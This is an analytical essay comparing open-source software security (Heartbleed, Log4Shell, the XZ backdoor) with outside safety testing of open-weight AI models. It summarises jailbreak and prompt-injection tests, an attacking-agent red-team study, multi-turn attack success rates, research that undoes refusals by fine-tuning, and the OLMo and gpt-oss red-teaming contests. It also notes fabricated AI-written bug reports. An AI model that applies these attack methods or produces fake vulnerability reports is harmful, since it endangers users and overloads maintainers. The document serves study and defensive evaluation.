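Even a large project can have neglected parts. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) found that faults in the kernel's sound code lasted a long time and suggested that this might be because few people write that code. Anyone who relies on the sound code depends on those few people, even though thousands may work on Linux as a whole.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils

OpenSSL is a program that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions of OpenSSL since March 2012 and let attackers read private keys and passwords. Between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

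At the time of Heartbleed, in April 2014, OpenSSL had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had a backlog of almost 1,500 unresolved issues. The project had also left useful tools unused. Its records show fixes prompted by Coverity, an automated code scanner, from 2006 until January 2009, then no further mention of Coverity until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed.

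After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which raised money for critical open-source projects. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and other donations paid for two more developers. Between 2014 and 2016, people reported 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, about 30 a year, compared with 4 a year before Heartbleed. Of the 91, 86 were in publicly readable code written before Heartbleed.

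Walden counted 51 people who contributed code to OpenSSL in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 554 in the five and a half years after it, although 331 of the newcomers contributed only once. Publicity and money arrived together, so the case can't show how much each achieved. It does show that a project may have few known flaws only because nobody has looked for them. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) likewise suggested that the sudden attention in 2014 might explain part of OpenSSL's high vulnerability count.

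Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a program that a great many applications written in Java use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. The flaw dated from 2013 but became public only in December 2021. Log4j's maintainers were volunteers with other jobs. Two months after the flaw became public, Microsoft and Google put up $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for open-source security work.

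The flaw in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. The tool's long-standing maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. Most Linux users hadn't yet received the bad version. Distributors such as Red Hat had their own staff deal with the affected releases, and Collin published a clean version in May.

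Paid company employees discovered Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor. Engineers at Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell, and Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor while investigating slow SSH logins. Openness helped them. Freund, for example, could trace the delay into the source code without asking anyone's permission, though he was also partly lucky.

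Linux is the best case for openness, and employees do most of the work on it. By the Linux Foundation's counts in the mid-2010s, paid developers made more than 80% of changes to the kernel. Their employers sell products that run on Linux or otherwise depend on it. Allbery thinks large projects will be fine because they have mostly switched from volunteers to paid staff. He worries about the many small projects, which usually have one maintainer and occasional help.

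### AI tools and the shortage of people to make repairs

AI tools have made security flaws easier to find than to fix, and this has exposed how few people are available to fix them. Torvalds had thought that finding a bug was the harder part.

At first, AI tools mainly produced bad reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that he estimates is in use in up to 30 billion places. The project used to pay outsiders between $500 and $10,000 for each security flaw they reported. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg said that about one report in six used to be real, but the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30. One convincing AI-written report concerned a function that didn't exist in curl. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026. After a month's break, he began accepting reports again, without rewards, according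 to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

Bad reports take up time because somebody has to read them. Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Axios that a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. If one in 20 is real, a maintainer would spend 40 to 160 hours on reports for each real flaw, compared with 12 to 48 hours at the old rate of one in six. Some fake reports take less time, but most small projects have no time set aside for any of them.

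The same technology is much more useful to someone who knows the code. Stenberg said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that every other method had missed. By April 2026 the reports from outsiders had improved too. Samsen Knowledge's *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood* relayed statements from maintainers of curl, the Linux kernel and HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. It said that reports had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that different tools often reported the same flaw. Good reports take more work than bad ones because a maintainer can't just close them.

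Some maintainers have refused the extra work. Nick Wellnhofer was the volunteer maintainer of libxml2, which Apple, Google and Microsoft have used to read structured data. In June 2025 he complained of spending hours every week on security reports without pay. He announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug and no longer wait for a fix before making them public. He later stepped down.

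The largest count of unrepaired flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Through the project, Anthropic gives about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws, and also uses the model to search open-source projects. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that researchers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious and confirmed about 91% as real flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

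The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low repair rate. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic said the rate was low because many reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing repairs were overloaded.

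The age of the reports now explains less of the low repair rate. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, or 12%. Many of those reports must have been recent, but Anthropic had already made 1,596 of them by late May. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by then, maintainers had fixed fewer than 40% of those flaws more than five months later. Unannounced repairs would raise that percentage.

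Organizations with paid staff have moved faster. Mozilla, which employs the main developers of the open-source browser Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another of Anthropic's tools to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic didn't say how severe those flaws were or how many were left unrepaired.

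### What companies did with their own money

Before Heartbleed, some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, free encryption software that took in $2,000 a year. It saved them the expense of writing or buying their own and paying someone to test it. Determining whether they also cut their existing security teams would require their budgets from before and after they adopted OpenSSL.

Companies' spending after failures is easier to see. They funded the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed and Alpha-Omega after Log4Shell. Google went further and made its own version of OpenSSL, BoringSSL, for Chrome and Android. It also runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Walden found the method of discovery in 16 OpenSSL vulnerability reports, and nine of them credited OSS-Fuzz. Google invested in OpenSSL's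 security even though volunteers were working on it, but the biggest investments came after volunteers had visibly failed to keep up.

In 2026 companies began paying before a disaster, though after the flood of AI reports had started. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also promised the project up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in cash donations to open-source organizations. The credits can help maintainers find flaws and draft repairs, but someone still has to check the results, and in Stenberg's experience patches written by AI are never good.

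The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a project called Akrites in June to supply some of the missing people. Its members contribute engineers and money to a shared team that coordinates reports and repairs, so that a maintainer deals with one partner instead of many. Fixes go back into each project's original code. If a critical project has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it. The founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Meta and Mistral, which cite the benefits of openness for security, aren't founding members, and neither gave to the March grants. Their absence doesn't show how much they spend on their own projects, such as Meta's React.

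Allbery doubts that money can keep volunteers involved. Many maintainers have full-time jobs and no spare time for paid work, and few could give up a stable salary for a grant. He also asked why a volunteer would keep working on a project after a corporate group had taken it over for not meeting the group's standards. Wheeler (2026), a Linux Foundation employee who doesn't work on Akrites, clarified that Akrites would step in only where a project has no active maintainer. This addresses the concern about takeovers but not the one about motivation. Company spending might crowd out some volunteer work, just as government grants can crowd out some private donations.

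### From code to weights

Software that an organization writes and publishes itself is a closer precedent for Meta's or Mistral's models than OpenSSL, a small volunteer project with wealthy users. The developer of an open-weight model is usually a company with money, and many of the outsiders who might test it are academics or volunteers. Mozilla's staff repaired those 271 Firefox flaws even though anyone could have offered patches. Publishing code evidently doesn't force an organization to leave repairs to the community, but an AI company might choose differently from Mozilla.

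Some lessons from software should apply to models. Outsiders are likely to concentrate on famous models, as they do on famous programs, so a model with few reported problems may simply have had few testers. Large numbers of reports are useful only if the developer has enough people to check and act on them.

Other parts of the argument depend on features of source code that weights lack.

| Step | Source code | Model weights |
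|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Read the code or run the program | Run the model or study its internal calculations |
| Locating the cause | Often a few specific lines | Usually spread across many weights |
| Making a repair | Edit those lines | Train the model further, or put a filter around it |
| Reviewing the repair | Read what changed, then run tests | Run tests, since the changed numbers explain little |
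| Sharing the repair | The maintainer merges it into a common copy | The developer trains and publishes a new version |

Stenberg's AI tools did well partly because they could compare code with the comments describing it or with a published specification, and flag disagreements. Model weights contain no comments, and although a developer can publish rules for how its model should behave, outsiders have to test the model's answers against those rules case by case.

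Jia Tan hid the XZ backdoor's malicious code in binary test files, which reviewers had no practical way to read. Freund discovered it from the program's behavior, when he noticed a delay and traced it to its source. Someone who gets a model to give dangerous instructions can seldom identify the weights responsible. A report of dangerous output is also harder to verify. Stenberg could dismiss the fake curl report because the function it described didn't exist, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, and people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

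An open-source software maintainer can accept fixes from two contributors and include both in the next version. But when two outsiders each fine-tune a model to fix a different problem, they produce two different models. They can average the models' weights, but nobody can read the averaged weights to check that both fixes survived. The outsiders can instead send the developer examples of each problem and leave the retraining to the developer.

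The incentives also differ. A company that runs a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL can lose its own passwords, so it has a selfish reason to find the flaw and install the fix. A model that will help someone make a weapon mostly endangers people other than the person running it, who may never notice the problem or may prefer a model that refuses less. Raymond's volunteers fixed problems that bothered them, but many users of open-weight models aren't bothered by a missing safeguard.

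## Who does outside safety work on open-weight models

Many users of open-weight models have no reason to look for missing safeguards, so that work falls to people with other motives, such as a wage, a grant or a product to sell. Those motives affect how much a developer could rely on the work, since a volunteer may stop after testing one model while a government institute may keep testing new ones for years.

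### Counting the work

The available counts show how many open models exist, not how many people check them. Hugging Face had 160,000 generative AI model repositories in January 2023 and 1.57 million in November 2024, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety. The Centre for Future Generations cited GitHub's figure of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier.

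Neither figure separates safety work from other work. It is hard to find published counts of safety papers that use open weights, of safety tools on GitHub and Hugging Face, or of flaws reported in open models, and such counts may not exist.

Such counts would also be hard to make. Researchers can count flaws in ordinary software because a shared public list gives each one a number. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, mostly don't get numbers, and ten people may report the same one in different words. Papers are hard to classify too, since a team may test a new attack on Llama only because it is free to download. Tools would be easier to count if somebody built the public registry of safeguards that Hugging Face asked for in 2025.

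*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the nearest thing to an overall assessment, calls the field nascent and describes research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited. Going by the first affiliation each author lists, 11 of the paper's 22 authors work at universities or university institutes, five at nonprofits, four at the UK AI Security Institute and two at companies. None lists Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Co-authors choose one another, so this isn't a representative sample of people working on the subject, but it doesn't appear to consist mainly of hobbyists.

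Unpaid volunteers are the hardest group to count because someone who finds a jailbreak may post it on a forum and never formally write it up. Some volunteers do take part in organized public exercises, such as those on the open models OLMo and gpt-oss.

### Six tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. At least six outside organizations tested it: two government institutes, a nonprofit and three security companies.

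Two of the companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had results within nine days. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models on tests of investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The third, Irregular, ran the model on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short, bounded tasks and solved three tasks that required several steps of exploitation and changing approach after a first failure.

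The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 less highly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated July 8, 2026, 22 days after the release. One test asked models to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Building an attack is harder than spotting a weakness, which may explain why the two quick tests gave more favorable results.

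The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports two kinds of test. One was 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

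The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no defenders. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a weaker Claude model. AISI treated this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on and couldn't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning.

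AISI concluded that the best open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 performed close to Opus 4.6 on at least some tasks, and their agreement makes that result more trustworthy. But two governments paid to answer much the same question, so the second test added less information than the first.

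The testers disagreed more about refusals. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. CAISI, though, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten other tasks, which involved building an attack but stated no bad intent.

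The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds more to stated intentions than to the danger of the task. This is a weakness because an attacker can leave out their purpose. It also makes the model useful to defenders, who need to perform many of the same tasks. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for this reason in July, after closed models blocked its requests.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, working as an agent, resisted all 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried, which used instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents to hijack the model. CAISI's report gave test results on cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards, three areas where Z.ai had published none. But Z.ai may have run tests that it didn't publish, and no evidence shows that it did less because it expected CAISI to step in, so the report doesn't establish that outside work replaced Z.ai's own.

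### A commissioned study of three other models

Six days after the date on CAISI's report, the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which includes the claim that for open-weight models "dedicated independent studies barely exist." Ubicloud hired another company, Superagent, to do the study, which compared the three open models with Claude Opus 4.8.

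Superagent first ran published safety tests covering five areas: harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, leaks of private data and faithfulness to a source document. It then had an AI agent, powered by GLM-5.2, invent new attacks, try them, and change its approach after each failed attack. An attack counted only if it worked again on a second run and passed two reviews. Unlike ordinary tests, Superagent's counted a model as failing if it refused in its final answer but gave the harmful content in its reasoning.

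| Model | Score on published tests (0–100) | Score against the attacking agent (0–100) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

The drop between the two scores is the study's most useful result. Anyone relying on the published tests would have rated Kimi and Nemotron almost level with Claude. Developers can train their models to do well on published tests, so a good score may partly reflect that training.

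The exact figures are less reliable. The agent made about a dozen attempts per model in each area, so a single success moved the score for that area by roughly eight points. A second run would also produce different attacks. Superagent tested Claude through Anthropic's service, which adds further protections around the model, but tested the open models with little around them. The results fairly compare what a customer gets by default, but not how well each developer trained its model. The study also discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped run and write it, which is a potential conflict of interest because Claude came first. Superagent also sells the kind of guardrails that the study recommends adding around models.

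Several groups have independently tested open-weight models, though there may be almost no such studies of Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a November 2025 report from the technology company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and held longer conversations that led up to a harmful request. The single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average and the conversations 64%. The conversations succeeded 26% of the time against Google's Gemma 3 and 93% against Mistral's Large 2.

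### Who paid, and whether developers answered

Rival developers also test one another's models. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 conducted for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous, so the comparison with Claude needs independent confirmation. The claim about GLM-5.3's cyber skill is better supported, because CAISI had already ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

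The table sets out who paid for each of these tests and how quickly it followed the release.

| Tester | Who paid | Open-weight models | Time after release | Known reply from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphistry and Semgrep, via Axios | Apparently the two companies themselves | GLM-5.2 | Up to 9 days | Z.ai didn't respond to Axios |
| CAISI | US government | GLM-5.2 | 22 days | None known |
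| AISI | UK government | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Two to six weeks; about three months | None known |
| SaferAI, via The Next Web | Unclear; SaferAI is a nonprofit | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Z.ai didn't answer TechCrunch |
| Superagent | Ubicloud | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra | About three months for DeepSeek | None known |
| Chang and colleagues | Cisco | Eight models | About 3 to 16 months | None known |
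| Fasano and colleagues | Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Unclear | None known |

Every tester in the table is an organization with paid staff. Volunteers are less likely to publish formal reports, so their absence from the table doesn't prove that they do little testing. Still, much of the published testing of open models comes from governments and from firms with products to sell, although companies credit "the community" with testing these models. Cisco, for example, used its own testing product and recommended professional AI security products in its report.

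Outside and inside work can also overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's own document, includes a section of cyber evaluations by Irregular, which tested GLM-5.2 from outside. Beam's developer rated the model's cyber risk partly by whether it exceeded that of comparable open-weight models. Published tests of other companies' models therefore help a developer judge its own. Such comparisons can also lower the standard, because each more capable open model makes the next one look less unusual.

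Z.ai may have changed its behavior after the tests of GLM-5.2, even though it didn't answer reporters. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing cybersecurity risk, while selected partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article doesn't connect the delay to the outside findings on GLM-5.2, and a more capable model would have justified more caution anyway.

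### Research that needs the weights

Most of these tests required only the ability to send a model prompts. Cisco tested eight models that way, and Superagent used commercial services. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which kept the test independent of Z.ai. CAISI could also have changed the model, but it left the trained refusals in place and warned that its results showed only how easily the model could be misused through prompting.

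People also run similar tests on closed models. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For its comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the skills of three closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, versions the public cannot get. This kind of testing is possible without open weights, but open weights make it cheaper and remove the need for the developer's permission.

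Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, requires access to the weights. Researchers feed the model text, record the numbers it computes at each stage, and look for patterns that match an idea, such as deception. They can also strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes. Developers of closed models usually let outsiders see only the model's output.

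Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, as their example of a release that enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's comparable model at the time, o1, showed users only a summary of its reasoning, so outsiders had few ways to study how a strong reasoning model worked. With R1, they could read all the reasoning and examine the calculations that produced it. One of the two studies Casper and colleagues cite came from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

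Researchers also need a model's weights to test changed versions of it. For example, they have to train the model to find out how much training it takes to undo its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that FAR.AI has published for this purpose. AISI also has a team whose research depends partly on access to weights.

Downloaded weights are also useful for science because they stay the same. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. It also tells reviewers that they may reject a paper for failing to justify conclusions drawn from a closed model.

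The cost of running large models limits who can do this research. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, and CAISI ran a version that stores each weight in one byte. The weights alone would not fit on five of the H200 chips that CAISI used, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Further training takes even more memory. A university group or hobbyist without that equipment has to study a smaller model and hope the results also apply to larger ones.

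### Shared tools

Outsiders also build tools that anyone can use, and companies have built many of the best-known safety filters. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Its license lets anyone adapt and deploy it freely, and it can give a reason for each decision, as Hugging Face noted. In 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small filter for text and images that applies rules written in plain language. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, also released a filter, WildGuard, in 2024.

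Tools for measuring safety more often come from universities, nonprofits and governments. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the browser-attack test that CAISI, an American agency, used on a Chinese model. CAISI ran the test with Inspect, free testing software from AISI, a British institute. Superagent took most of its published tests from academic groups. Sharing these tools saves a great deal of repeated effort and is probably the clearest case of outsiders doing work that a developer would otherwise have to do.

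Companies have an advantage in building filters because their services have millions of users, which gives them many examples of harmful requests. When one company shares its filter, that filter counts as outside work for every other developer that uses it. Economic theory suggests that a good free filter could lead other developers to stop building their own. Mistral still spent money building Shieldstral when Meta's and OpenAI's filters were already free. Mistral says that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, so it may have wanted something cheaper to run, or a product to show customers. This one case can't settle whether free filters generally replace developers' own spending.

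A free filter also does nothing until the company hosting a model installs it and pays to run it on every message.

### Which models get attention

Outside testers concentrate on the most capable new models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at its release. This is a sensible way to look for severe dangers on a limited budget, but the most capable models aren't necessarily the ones most people run. Of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, only five were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others.

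Closed models attract outside testers too, and sometimes more of them. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., 2026), which has 21 authors, tests six models, of which only Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has open weights. Researchers who want to influence what most people use may reasonably choose to test ChatGPT or Gemini rather than a model they can download.

Outside safety work also doesn't focus on the models with the weakest safeguards. A dashboard described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers using public tests related to the EU's AI rules. Z.ai scored 59.3, just behind xAI and ahead of Google at 50.9. Meta scored 33.9, DeepSeek 31.6 and Mistral 17.9. Mistral's model had also done worst in Cisco's tests of long conversations. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had six separate examinations, while Mistral appears in this report only in surveys of many developers.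 Mistral's models are less capable, so their failures may be less dangerous, but a business using one would still want to know about them.

The surveys don't fully agree on how open models compare with closed ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a December tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. That fits the low scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral on the EU dashboard, but not Z.ai's score. Both results could be right, because an agent can fail in ways that a test of single questions wouldn't reveal.

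Chinese institutions have begun regular monitoring of their own. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces a Concordia AI platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including American ones. Concordia set it up partly because one-off outside tests don't show whether a developer's models are getting safer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds persuasion to the risks that outsiders test for.

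Outside testers pay less attention to subjects other than cybersecurity, and a model that does well on one subject can do very badly on another. In early 2026, the *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* from EuroSafeAI, a group in Zurich, gave the earlier GLM-5 a score of 96 for resisting political manipulation and propaganda, but zero for sticking to documented facts about disputed historical events. None of the cyber tests of GLM-5.2 would have found a problem like that.

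Derivative models get the least attention. The testers described here mostly examined models as their developers had published them, and when a company fine-tunes one of those models on its own data, no outsider has checked the version it runs.

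## What organized public testing of open-weight models has found

Paid staff at governments, nonprofits and companies have run most of the published tests of open-weight models. Two large exercises let almost anyone take part, and in both the developer helped judge the results. These exercises come closest to directly testing the claim that a crowd of outsiders makes an open-weight model safer.

### The OLMo bug bounty

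In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took part in a bug bounty for its open model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 reports over two days, and that the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the total at $7,850, paid to 48 people.

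Testers had to find fault with OLMo's model card, the document that describes what the model is for and how well it performs. A single bad answer was not supposed to be enough. If the card gave a 95% refusal rate for some kind of toxic question, a tester could show that the real rate was lower. A tester could also show that the card had left out a dangerous use. According to AI Village's *Rubric*, judges considered whether the report contradicted the card, whether published tests already covered the problem, and whether the evidence was sound. The judges came from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product safety.

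Most testers typed prompts into a web page from the security startup Dreadnode, which logged every prompt and answer so that nobody could report only the failures. Reports then went to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform where judges could reply and ask for more evidence.

McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the judges accepted, but the payments give a minimum. Dustin Farley, a newcomer to AI testing, wrote in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he received $2,350 in total, from bounties for nine reports and a prize for his body of work. If each of the other 47 people had at least one report of their own accepted, the total was at least 56, or 28% of the 200. That is well above the one in six that curl's maintainer used to see, but the OLMo judges coached people in person and sometimes paid $50 for a single prompt.

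The published accounts also omit the staff time, which was clearly large. The judges worked nonstop through the weekend and reviewed each report by hand, according to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the tester had shown one more example of a known weakness. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* reports that a 2023 trial event at Howard University needed about one grader for every five testers. At that ratio, testing OLMo would have required about 100 graders, although the Howard testers attempted set challenges and produced a few hundred submissions in an hour.

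The documented changes were mostly to the model card, which can help careful users but doesn't stop someone who wants a harmful answer. One change added a warning that a simple way of disguising malicious requests cut OLMo's refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%. While reading the reports, the judges also found a mistake in the event's setup. When OLMo's separate filter, WildGuard, flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, when it should have refused outright. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but they describe no retraining.

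OLMo's public weights contributed little to this testing. Testers sent prompts, and McGregor and colleagues list as one of the event's limitations that it lacked tools for stronger attacks, including attacks that use the weights. AI Village had already run a similar event in 2023, when about 2,200 people tested models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### One report, from discovery to repair

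Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, won the prize for the best single report and described his work in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He noticed that OLMo's model card didn't mention legal advice, so he asked the model to summarize laws that don't exist, and it described them. The table follows his report and adds the steps that repairing the model itself would require.

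| Step | Who does it | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a weak point in the model card | Shea-Blymyer, with advice from the organizers | Yes |
| Write eight prompts, measure how often they work, send a report | Shea-Blymyer | Yes |
| Read the report and ask for 20 prompts | Judges | Yes |
| Write 12 more prompts and resubmit | Shea-Blymyer | Yes |
| Decide that the evidence shows a flaw | Judges | Yes |
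| Add a warning to the model card | Judges, for Ai2 | Yes |
| Retrain the model or adjust its filter | Ai2 | Not documented |
| Test the corrected version and publish it | Ai2 | Not documented |

The developer's panel did three of the six completed steps, and Ai2 would have to do both remaining steps. A developer can hire people to do the judging, as Ai2 in effect did by sharing it with UL. The last three steps are harder to hand over because they change the developer's official documentation and model.

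Farley's reports took more of the judges' time. He submitted one at 3 a.m. after running 20 prompts 25 times each. The judges asked for more data, then further revisions, before accepting it. He also visited their table to ask what a model card was.

Outsiders can do more of the diagnosis if a developer publishes more than the weights. The interpretability company Goodfire looked for the causes of unwanted behavior in Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model, by studying the examples of good and bad answers used to train it. Ai2 says Goodfire also needed partly trained versions of the model and the training recipes.

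### The gpt-oss challenge

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models and opened a three-week red-teaming contest on the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Under the rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team could submit up to five findings, with the prompts and outputs that demonstrated them. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, how many people it could affect, its novelty, how easily others could reproduce it, and the insight behind the method. Ten winners would split the $500,000 prize fund equally. Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

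The rules let entrants study the weights but not change them, which ruled out fine-tuning, the attack for which public weights matter most. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that before release the company itself fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that the result still fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety framework.

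More than 5,900 people joined the contest and submitted more than 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a Munich research center whose team placed in the top 20. At five findings each, 600 entries could contain 3,000 findings. A single judge spending one hour on each entry would have needed 15 full-time weeks, but the schedule allowed 16 days for the whole panel.

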